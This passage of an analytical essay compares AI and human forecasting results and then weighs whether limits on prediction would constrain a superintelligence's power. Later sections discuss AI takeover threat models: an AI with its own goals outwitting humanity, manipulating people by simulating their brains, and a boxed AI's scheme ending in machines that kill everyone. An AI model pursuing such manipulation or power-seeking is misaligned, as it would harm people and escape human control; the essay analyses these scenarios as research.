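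Good Judgment also doubts the institute's claim that the market questions test judgement about unusual events. The institute's examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases help a great deal with both. Good Judgment adds that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

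The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. It does not appear to have published results by early December.

### Why copying the market scores well

Forecasters on ForecastBench can do well on market questions by copying the market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

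Dominus therefore tested whether any entries had beaten the market. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. With so many entries, a few will seem to beat the price by luck, so Dominus used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5 per cent. After the correction, no entry had demonstrably beaten the market.

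Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for its high score, which came partly from the same questions.

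The adjusted score compares the 442 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one they were shown. Dominus describes the entries as having done worse than the price they were shown, which would have been easier to beat. Where both prices are known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an entry that copied the older price would seem to lose to the market. Measured against the older price instead, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, or 75 per cent, scored no better than someone who submitted that price unchanged.

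AI systems that can search the news and already have the market price can still forecast worse than that price, because changing it helps only if the new figure is closer to the event's true probability. A forecaster therefore has to know both whether the price is too high or too low and roughly by how much. A forecast's expected error grows with the square of its distance from the true probability. Suppose the price is 30 per cent and the true probability is 40 per cent. A forecaster who says 40 per cent will improve on the price by 0.01, but one who says 55 per cent will do worse than the market, even though the price was indeed too low.

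Market prices are also already accurate, because they combine what many traders know. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts. Collective forecasts broadly matched how often events happened, though with systematic errors in some important areas. On ForecastBench, about half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100, which leaves little room to improve on the price.

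The institute runs its own basic models with and without the market price. In Dominus' analysis, they scored 51.5 on the published scale without it, barely better than forecasting 50 per cent every time. With it they scored 68.1, but submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 70.9. This shows that most of a respectable score can come from the traders' price, though it is weak evidence about Cassi because these models had no search tools.

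Some leading entries' forecasts are very close to market prices. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67 per cent of questions. This match does not prove copying, because two good forecasters will both give about 1 per cent when an event is nearly ruled out. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

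The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024 with those of the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market data. In September 2025, superforecasters were 100 per cent sure of a rate cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was at one point below 90 per cent. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score was less than 0.01 better than that of a 92 per cent forecast. The test covers very few decisions because the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year.

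The market results show that many AI systems still make avoidable errors, because they could have done better by relying on the market forecast available to them. This is learning error, however large the irreducible error may be.

### Metaculus's professional forecasters

Metaculus has run a more direct comparison since 2024, in which people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. It selects the people, called Pros, for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which ten Pros answered 99 scored questions on subjects such as elections, company filings and petrol prices. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

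Metaculus compares teams. The Pro team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of the Pros' forecasts, and the bot team's is the median of the ten best bots'. Metaculus chooses those ten by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions cannot get a bot into the team. If the event happens, the bot team scores

$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}\right)$$

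A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. An average of −20 means that the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was typically about 82 per cent of the probability the Pros gave it.

The table combines the spring report with Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 per cent interval |
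|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

In mid-2025, the Pros still led the bots by a margin that was very unlikely to be luck (Metaculus gave a p-value of 0.00001), and Metaculus saw no clear trend towards parity. By the next comparison, the gap had almost closed. Both the bots' underlying models and the software that plans their searches and combines their forecasts had improved. A simple bot that Metaculus ran with one search and a prompt of about 30 lines placed second out of 96 in mid-2025, but the best bot of that kind placed only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

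As a team, the Pros still did slightly better than the bots in both 2026 seasons, but neither lead was statistically significant. Individual Pros had a clearer advantage, with nine of the ten beating every individual bot in spring and four doing so in summer. The bots came closer as a team because combining forecasts probably helps them more than it helps the Pros. The Pros could read each other's forecasts and arguments, so their individual answers already drew on the group's knowledge.

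Simply adding more bots does not help, because averaging can't correct mistakes that most of them share. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far below the top ten's −0.26.

### The first AI win of a Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to both people and bots. In summer 2025 a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first top-ten finish for any bot in the series. *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) quotes Ben Wilson of Metaculus, who warned that the contest had only 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs. In spring 2026 a bot from another company, Preseen, came third, behind two people.

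An AI then won the summer 2026 Cup, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September. In early July, Metaculus's forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

The win is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with about 50 questions, luck has a large influence on who comes first. Several strong bots also entered, so one of them could have won even if none was better than the best person. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen and might be expected to emphasize its success, calls such results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

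A bot's rank also depends heavily on who else took part. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3 per cent, but most of the entrants it beat had skipped many of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it among only the entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and there it came 33rd of 54.

### Parity is not a limit

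The three sets of results are fairly consistent. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast short-term public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. This does not show that either is close to the limit of what can be predicted. Chess programs matched the world champion in the 1990s and then became far stronger, which was possible because the best human players still made many mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise calls its superforecaster score a human reference point that AI may exceed.

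The score at which AI catches up with people also depends partly on when researchers measure it. A system that improves steadily will match human accuracy at some point, so only its later results can show whether it has reached a limit there.

Current AI forecasters still seem to make avoidable errors. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight scored higher at the higher level. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, although both versions used the same news service. More reasoning about much the same information improved the forecasts, so not all of the error was irreducible. de Neufville adds that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, are sometimes overconfident, and can't open some web pages that people can read. The web access problem should be easy to fix.

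### What a ceiling would look like

If forecasters were approaching a real limit, new AI systems would keep improving at other difficult tasks but stop improving on fresh forecasting questions. Systems built in different ways would also level off at about the same score.

Similar scores among AI forecasters are not enough to show that they have reached a limit on prediction. In spring 2026, none of the top ten bots was clearly better than the others. But when Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers, the ten highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Systems that share a model will share many of its mistakes, much as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge shared one small sample. Similar scores would be convincing evidence of a limit only if the systems used separately trained models and found information in different ways.

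If every improvement in AI also helps the Pros, both bots and Pros could become much more accurate while the gap between them stays near zero. A near-zero gap that lasts for years would therefore not prove that accuracy had stopped rising. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. Comparisons with market prices have the same weakness if AI systems trade in those markets.

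A better yardstick is an old, unchanged AI system, which researchers can run on each new set of questions to measure how far newer systems beat it. Metaculus does something close to this with its own bots, which have used nearly the same prompt since 2024. Among these bots in spring 2026, o3, the best model of mid-2025, scored 8.5, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 even with extra reasoning. This is at most weak evidence of levelling off, because GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 on the same questions, the uncertainty around each score is several points, and bots with better search and planning outscored all of them.

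Small samples make a plateau hard to recognize. The interval for spring 2026 implies that the bot team's score on a single question typically differed from its average by about 18 points. With that much variation, detecting a true average lead of 2 points with reasonable reliability would take about 650 questions that both teams had answered, but Metaculus had only 99. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer, so that change isn't enough to establish whether progress has slowed.

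### Scott Alexander's test

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 2 July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed treating the next few years as a test of this prediction. He writes that if AI reaches top human accuracy and then levels off, Kapoor and Narayanan may also be right about other skills, such as persuasion and research. If AI becomes far more accurate than the best people, he writes, we should expect it to far surpass them at other skills too. He thinks one year will give a good idea of the answer and two years should be decisive.

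If AI forecasters beat strong human teams by a wide margin on many new questions, that would show that human accuracy was not the limit. If their accuracy levelled off instead, the result would be harder to interpret. It could mean that events are unpredictable, that AI developers had run into a temporary obstacle, or that all the systems lacked the same information. Even a real ceiling would apply only to the kind of question tested and the information available, which here are mostly questions about the next few weeks or months and public information.

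A two-year plateau may not settle the question, though two years could well be enough to show that there is no plateau. The results since July do not yet favour either side. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. There is good evidence that AI equals top humans, but the claim that it beats them depends mainly on one Cup and a narrow lead on ForecastBench's market questions, and the Metaculus Pros were still marginally ahead in summer.

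Agreement between the best human forecasters and the best AI systems may not mean that both have reached the limit of prediction, because they may share a bias. Alexander reports that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A single surprise proves little, but a better forecaster could correct a persistent bias. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem here.

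The test also leaves out long-range questions, since nobody can score them in time. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster's was between 5 and 10 per cent. The agreement is some evidence that the AI systems can reason like a skilled person, but it can't show that any of the three estimates is right.

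The standard contests also leave out questions about what would happen if someone acted differently, which is often what a government or company most needs to know. Alexander says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?" around late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now studying such forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position, or change one decision and see what follows. Replaying games would also let them estimate the best possible score for a forecast made from that position, and measure how far below it people and AI systems fall.

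## The argument that unpredictability limits a superintelligence

Several writers have argued that a superintelligence would gain much less in politics and business than in chess, because human affairs are too unpredictable to reward extra intelligence. They put the argument in different ways, but most versions fit the same outline:

1. Prediction in social and political affairs has a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise.
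2. Humans, alone or with simple tools, are already close to the ceiling.
3. Success in these affairs depends on prediction.
4. Greater intelligence would therefore add little to success in them.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) derives ceilings on prediction from physics. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) claims that humans are near the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, so their claim is about advanced AI in general. *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) applies the argument to long-range strategy.

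Even if prediction has a ceiling, humans could be well below it. Suppose the best possible Brier score on some set of political questions is 0.08. If the best human forecasters score 0.09, a superintelligence could improve on them by at most 0.01. If they score 0.16, it could halve their error. The first premise is about irreducible error, and the second is about learning error.

### Chaos and the pinball table

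In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He thought it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson answer him with chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow so fast, exponentially, that approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. For example, the best weather simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the location's past weather. A superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power would face the same problem, because it could not measure the atmosphere perfectly.

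In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a pinball table with three round disks near the top. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them. To make prediction as easy as possible, Heninger assumes that the table is flat and frictionless, the disks are perfect circles and the ball never loses speed.

Now take two possible paths of the ball, a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, heading for a disk of radius $R$. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet its surface at angles that differ by at least $d_0/R$. Reflection doubles the difference, so the ball leaves in one of two directions at least $2d_0/R$ apart. If the next disk is a distance $L$ away, the gap between the paths has grown to at least $2L/R$ times its original size when the ball gets there. After $n$ bounces,

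$$d_n \ge \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^n d_0$$

With disks 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart, the gap between the two paths grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the gap starts at the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, 12 bounces multiply it by at least 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres or more. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the centre of the next disk, the other misses the disk.

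The uncertainty principle allows something as heavy as a steel ball to be placed much more precisely than this, though Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules it out. A rough calculation for an 80-gram ball puts the limit at about $10^{-17}$ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Even that precision would make only about ten more bounces predictable, because each tenfold improvement adds about 1.4.

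The same arithmetic shows that better information helps little at first, then a great deal, and eventually not at all. Suppose one forecaster knows the ball's position to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre and another knows it to the width of an atom. After four bounces, both still know where the ball is to within a millimetre. After nine, the second forecaster's error is a fifth of a millimetre, while the formula puts the first one's at nearly two metres, which means she has no idea where the ball is. A few bounces later, the second forecaster has no idea either.

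### Ceilings in society

Heninger and Johnson write that chaos is harder to prove in messy systems than in simple ones, and they do not claim to have proved it for society. The fivefold growth in the pinball example comes from the geometry of the table, and nobody has a comparable number for a parliament or a revolution. The calculation proves that some physical systems have a ceiling on prediction, but it does not identify one in politics.

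Chaos also leaves some things predictable. January in Paris will be colder than July, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. The exceptions are systems whose statistics change unpredictably, or that can settle into different patterns depending on how they start. Politics may well be like that, since a revolution can change how a country behaves for decades.

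The computer scientist Neil Lawrence reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a particular physical system. He says that, far enough ahead, "things become too misty to compute any more" (quoted in Sotala's 2016 preprint on the feasibility of superintelligence). Errors in a forecaster's model accumulate with each step into the future, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation. Because intelligent decisions depend on predictions, Lawrence infers that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

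Better evidence for ceilings on prediction in society comes from the experiments and simulations described earlier. The same songs did much better in some of the eight parallel markets than in others, and even perfect knowledge of each simulated Twitter post left much of its spread unexplained. These results hold whether or not society is chaotic in the physicist's sense. The music markets differed from the weather in that their early results made later ones much easier to predict, whereas in a chaotic system new uncertainty keeps growing however long the forecaster has been watching.

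The empirical studies therefore support the first premise when it refers to a particular outcome, set of inputs and forecast horizon, but they don't support a single limit on how well all social and political events can be predicted. Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well 25 years ahead, while models of armed conflict often cannot predict which peaceful country will see fighting next month.

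### Are humans near the ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They say machines dominate chess because it rewards very fast calculation, which most tasks do not require. They write that in many other areas much of the error is irreducible, which limits accuracy, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their self-interest. In these comparisons, the trained people may work in teams and use simple automated tools.

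Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepts that prediction has real limits but denies that humans must be close to them. Weather forecasters, for example, relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until modern meteorology gave them reliable signs to look for, according to the 2016 preprint. The atmosphere was just as chaotic then. A proof in 1900 that nobody could forecast the weather a month ahead would not have shown that forecasts for the next day were already as good as they could be.

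Sotala also suggests why people might be well below the limit. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein indicates that people who imagine how a situation will develop can usually handle only about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The predictions were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. Less skilled experts considered only two of the three factors and relied mostly on their political views. An AI with a larger working memory could follow many more causes at once, and could add the government's reluctance to its model after seeing the mistake.

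This is plausible, but adding causes to a model improves its forecasts only if the modeller knows how they interact. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models with thousands of variables predicted barely better than a model with four. The tournament results support Sotala more strongly, because superforecasters extracted much more information than untrained people from largely the same public sources. Sotala's preprint went further and concluded that limits on prediction hardly constrain AI in practice. The revised paper's abstract omits that conclusion and says only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

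The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It points out that there is no single human level, since the best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a large city, who will lose to the best in the world. Methods also keep improving. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, and someone in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters, whom teams with better tools later surpassed. The group adds that evolution did not select people for their Brier scores, a measure of forecasting accuracy, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the best possible ones.

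These are good reasons not to assume that the current record is the limit, but they do not show how far away the limit is. The AI Futures Project compares the assumption to seeing the fastest person run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. But records also keep falling in fields with little room for improvement. The men's 100-metre record fell from 9.95 seconds in 1968 to 9.58 in 2009, and nobody expects a human to run it in five seconds. The group admits that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the room for improvement there "may not be very much".

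### What would prove the forecasting prediction wrong

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events are already falsifying both of their predictions. For the forecasting prediction, it cited evidence that language models were on course to match superforecasters by mid-2027. AI systems reached rough parity sooner, but parity is consistent with the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people. So far, the best AI systems have no clear lead over strong human teams.

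It may also be hard to agree on when the prediction has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for "well-known but minor human limitations", such as poor calibration. These limitations may not be minor, since removing bias and noise in the statistical model of the forecasting tournament lowered even superforecasters' expected Brier score by about a quarter. If an AI beat superforecasters by that much just by being more consistent, readers could disagree about whether the prediction had failed or the result fell within the allowance.

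The comparison between AI and people also depends on which tools the people can use. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have the help of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is almost true by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves the human team. The objection is right about that broad claim, but it does not apply to the forecasting prediction, which allows people only simple tools and so could turn out to be false.

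Chess suggests that teams of people and AI may eventually do no better than AI alone. For some years, a person working with a computer could beat the strongest program, but by about 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the person had nothing left to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute this to the speed of computers, but the reply also cites protein structure prediction, where speed was not the obstacle. Human methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before an AI system reached about 90 per cent, so a long plateau in human performance does not prove that people have reached a limit. However, the example is weak evidence that election forecasts have as much room to improve, because a protein's structure depends on stable physical laws, whereas an election can depend on a scandal that has not happened yet.

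The forecasting studies don't settle whether the second premise is true. Ordinary people and many experts are clearly far from the limit, but the best teams may be close to it.

### Long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking, but they claim its advantage would be much smaller in setting long-term strategy for a company or a country. They are replying to the fear that an AI with goals of its own could outwit humanity. They think the usual comparison, between such an AI and people without AI, is unfair because people will have powerful AI tools for shorter tasks. They therefore compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI.

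Barak and Edelman doubt that "three-dimensional chess" works outside games. They mean a strategy that makes sense only as a huge tree of moves and countermoves, such as sacrificing a queen in chess for an advantage 20 moves later. Outside games, they expect unforeseen events would soon make most of the tree irrelevant. If an AI chief executive pursued such a strategy, the board would also have to trust it blindly for years. If an AI adviser instead recommended selling a product at a loss and explained that this would increase the firm's market share, people could follow the reasoning and check the results.

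They expect a forecaster's errors to grow the further ahead the forecast is, until they are as large as those of a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, neither skill nor computing power helps. They cite Tetlock's advice to superforecasters to concentrate on questions that are too hard for a simple rule but not so hard that nobody can beat chance.

The pinball example follows this pattern. In the forecasting tournament, skill mattered more as the horizon lengthened to 60 days, but few questions stayed open long enough to show when the advantage starts to shrink. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes suggest that the timing depends heavily on the subject. A country's leaders face some questions where the advantage lasts and others where it shrinks sooner, so the length of a plan is a poor guide to how much intelligence can improve it.

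### The cognitive scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership rewards intelligence less than technical work does. Their evidence is Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, taken from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The average score is 5, and one standard deviation is about 2 points.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
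|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

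Doctors and economists scored higher than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. But the average head of a large company scored higher than only about 80 per cent of men. They consider it implausible that companies are simply failing to hire cleverer people, given that the heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors.

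AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's article, takes chaos seriously but doubts this interpretation. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma. If few people have both high intelligence and those qualities, employers and voters have to compromise, even if intelligence is very useful to a leader.

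The effect can be large. Suppose that one man in a thousand has a score three standard deviations above average, that one in a thousand has outstanding charisma, and that the two are unrelated. Then only one man in a million has both. Sweden has about three million men of working age, so about three would qualify. That is far too few to run all its large companies, and high pay can't increase their number. An AI developer isn't limited to a fixed population and might be able to build a system with both qualities.

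The table also shows that the average score among chief executives rises with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, which fits Barak and Edelman's theory badly. They chose the leadership jobs because these involve decisions over longer periods or about more people. The heads of the largest companies presumably make the most far-reaching decisions, yet they score almost as high as lawyers. Larger companies may attract more able applicants, but the comparison still suggests that companies value intelligence more as the decisions get bigger.

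A better test would compare leaders in the same job to see whether those with higher scores got better results. Even that test would cover only the range of human ability, and we could learn little from it about a system far outside that range. The Swedish figures are therefore weak evidence about how well a superintelligence would run a company or a country.

AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains when events are chaotic, though it adds that finding good rules of thumb for such events can be difficult. But it thinks people with narrow AI tools probably still could not compete with a superintelligence. It thinks Barak and Edelman's argument shows that the gap between them may be smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

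### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that intelligence brings great power to manipulate others. They observe that a large advantage in intelligence can be of little help in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But a dog can't understand an argument, so most of the owner's advantage is useless for persuading it. The owner can still offer the dog something tastier, or put the bone on a high shelf next time.

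Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that this makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. AI Impacts applies this to a superintelligence that manipulates someone by simulating their brain, trying thousands of messages on the copy and sending the one that works. Chaos in networks of neurons typically makes their activity unpredictable in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would soon behave differently from the original.

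That is a serious obstacle to perfect control of a person, but ordinary persuasion does not require simulating a brain. Fraudsters rely on rules of thumb about fear, greed and trust, and they can approach many people and concentrate on those who respond. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is clearly predictable, and that rules of thumb may be the best way to predict it. It thinks the limit on how far people can be manipulated may be fairly low, and suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, a check it had not yet made.

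Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuasion that goes against a person's own interests. They criticize tests of AI persuasion because participants usually have little or nothing to lose. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. This is a reasonable criticism, but it also means there is little direct evidence for the prediction. The AI Futures Project replies as it does about forecasting, arguing that the most persuasive person so far is a poor guide to what is possible, because someone who had only met the people of one village could not have guessed how charismatic Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan would be.

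Studies of life outcomes, elections and hit songs measure how well someone can predict what people will do, so they don't help determine how well a superintelligence could persuade people. A persuader needs only to change what people do. For example, an advertiser who raises a product's sales by a tenth may not know which customers the advertisement convinced.

### Does success depend on prediction?

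The third premise, as Heninger states it, is that you can't plan a strategy that works consistently if you can't predict what will happen. This is clearly true of some plans. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, setting off a long chain of events that ends with factories building the machines that kill everyone. No amount of intelligence would make this plan work, because it depends on the exact outcome of one unpredictable event after another.

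But an intelligent planner would not choose that plan. Professional pinball players are much better than beginners, although they can't predict a dozen bounces either. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, avoiding the part of the table where its path is chaotic. Heninger sees this as a limit on skill that players can only work around, while critics reply that the example refutes the premise. Both are partly right, because chaos limits what anyone can do among the three disks, but the highest possible score can't be inferred from the figure of 12 bounces.

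Whether politics has anything like those ramps is a harder question. A candidate who needs to win a close election has to depend on the voters. But many goals can be reached in more than one way, and a planner can choose one that relies on things that change slowly, such as a country's geography or the age of its population. More intelligence might help find such plans even if it hardly improved forecasts of individual events. Sotala cites a related point from Kahneman and Klein, who are very pessimistic about long-range political forecasting. They list poker and warfare as highly uncertain activities that still reward skill, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success, even though a good poker player doesn't know the next card.

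Critics also object that the argument proves too much. If unpredictability prevented greater intelligence from bringing greater power, humans should have little advantage over other apes, who live in the same chaotic world. Yet humans gained an enormous advantage by finding regularities that other apes had missed. A defender could answer that people have now found nearly all the regularities worth finding. This answer extends the second premise from forecasts of political events to every way in which anyone could influence them, and no study comes close to testing that larger claim.

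Political power also has sources other than foresight. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at hacking and technology research, but they compare these skills to the work of engineers and scientists, who seldom run countries. A government with far better weapons than its neighbours can dominate them even if it can't forecast their elections any better than they can. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they rely on people to stop AI systems from acquiring too much power, which limits on prediction would not do.

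The forecasting studies cannot show whether success depends on prediction, because the forecasters only observed events. The teams in the Dutch fertility contest could not influence whether people had children, for example by making childcare cheaper, and the superforecasters could not influence votes in the Italian parliament. Governments, companies and campaigners can act on the events they are trying to predict, and can change course when a plan starts to fail.

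## Influence and repeated action without accurate long-range forecasts

A campaign manager may have no idea who will win an election and still know that visiting voters at home helps her candidate. A forecast states how likely victory is, but her influence depends on how much her actions change that likelihood:

$$\text{effect of an action} = P(\text{success if she acts}) - P(\text{success if she does not})$$

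Suppose the candidate is level in the polls, and her final share of the vote typically differs from the polls by 3 percentage points (one standard deviation). Her chance of winning is 50 per cent, so the best forecast based on the polls has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If a message adds 1 point to her expected share, her chance rises to about 63 per cent. The best forecast then has an expected score of 0.23, so the result is almost as hard to predict as before, but she would win about 13 more of every 100 such elections.

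The campaign can also test whether the message works without predicting anyone's vote. It can show the message to a random half of a large sample and compare the two halves' opinions afterwards. The accidents that make individual votes unpredictable affect both halves about equally, so they largely cancel out in the comparison.

Accurate forecasts can mislead someone choosing an action. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Democrats choosing between Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as their presidential nominee. A forecaster might expect them to nominate Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, only in an economic crisis, when voters would probably reject the Republicans anyway. The forecaster could then correctly give Ocasio-Cortez a 90 per cent chance of winning if nominated and Newsom a 50 per cent chance, even if Newsom would do better with or without a crisis. A party that followed these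 forecasts would nominate the weaker candidate.

### A small advantage used many times

Suppose a bettor can find even-odds bets that she wins 55 per cent of the time. If she forecasts a 55 per cent chance of winning each bet, her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25. A forecasting tournament would need about 3,000 independent questions to detect a lead this small reliably.

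If she stakes a fraction $f$ of her wealth on each bet and wins with probability $p$, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

$$g = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. With $p = 0.55$ and $f = 0.1$, $g$ is about 0.005. After 1,000 independent bets her wealth has typically grown by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 150. She would still end up with less than she started with about 6 per cent of the time.

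A tenth is also the stake that makes her wealth grow fastest. If she overestimated her chance of winning at 60 per cent, the same reasoning would lead her to stake a fifth, and after 1,000 bets she would typically have lost 13 per cent of her money. She can profit without predicting the outcome of any single bet, but she needs to know roughly how large her advantage is.

Something like this may have happened on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that its system had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. The best AI forecasters were then only about as accurate as the best people, but an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced contract. This is one founder's account, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

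The founder did not expect to repeat the feat, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. A limit on bet size also greatly reduces the possible gains. If the bettor starts with $1,000 and nobody will accept a stake above $100, her average gain can't exceed $10 a bet. After 1,000 bets she would have at most $11,000 on average, or 11 times her starting amount.

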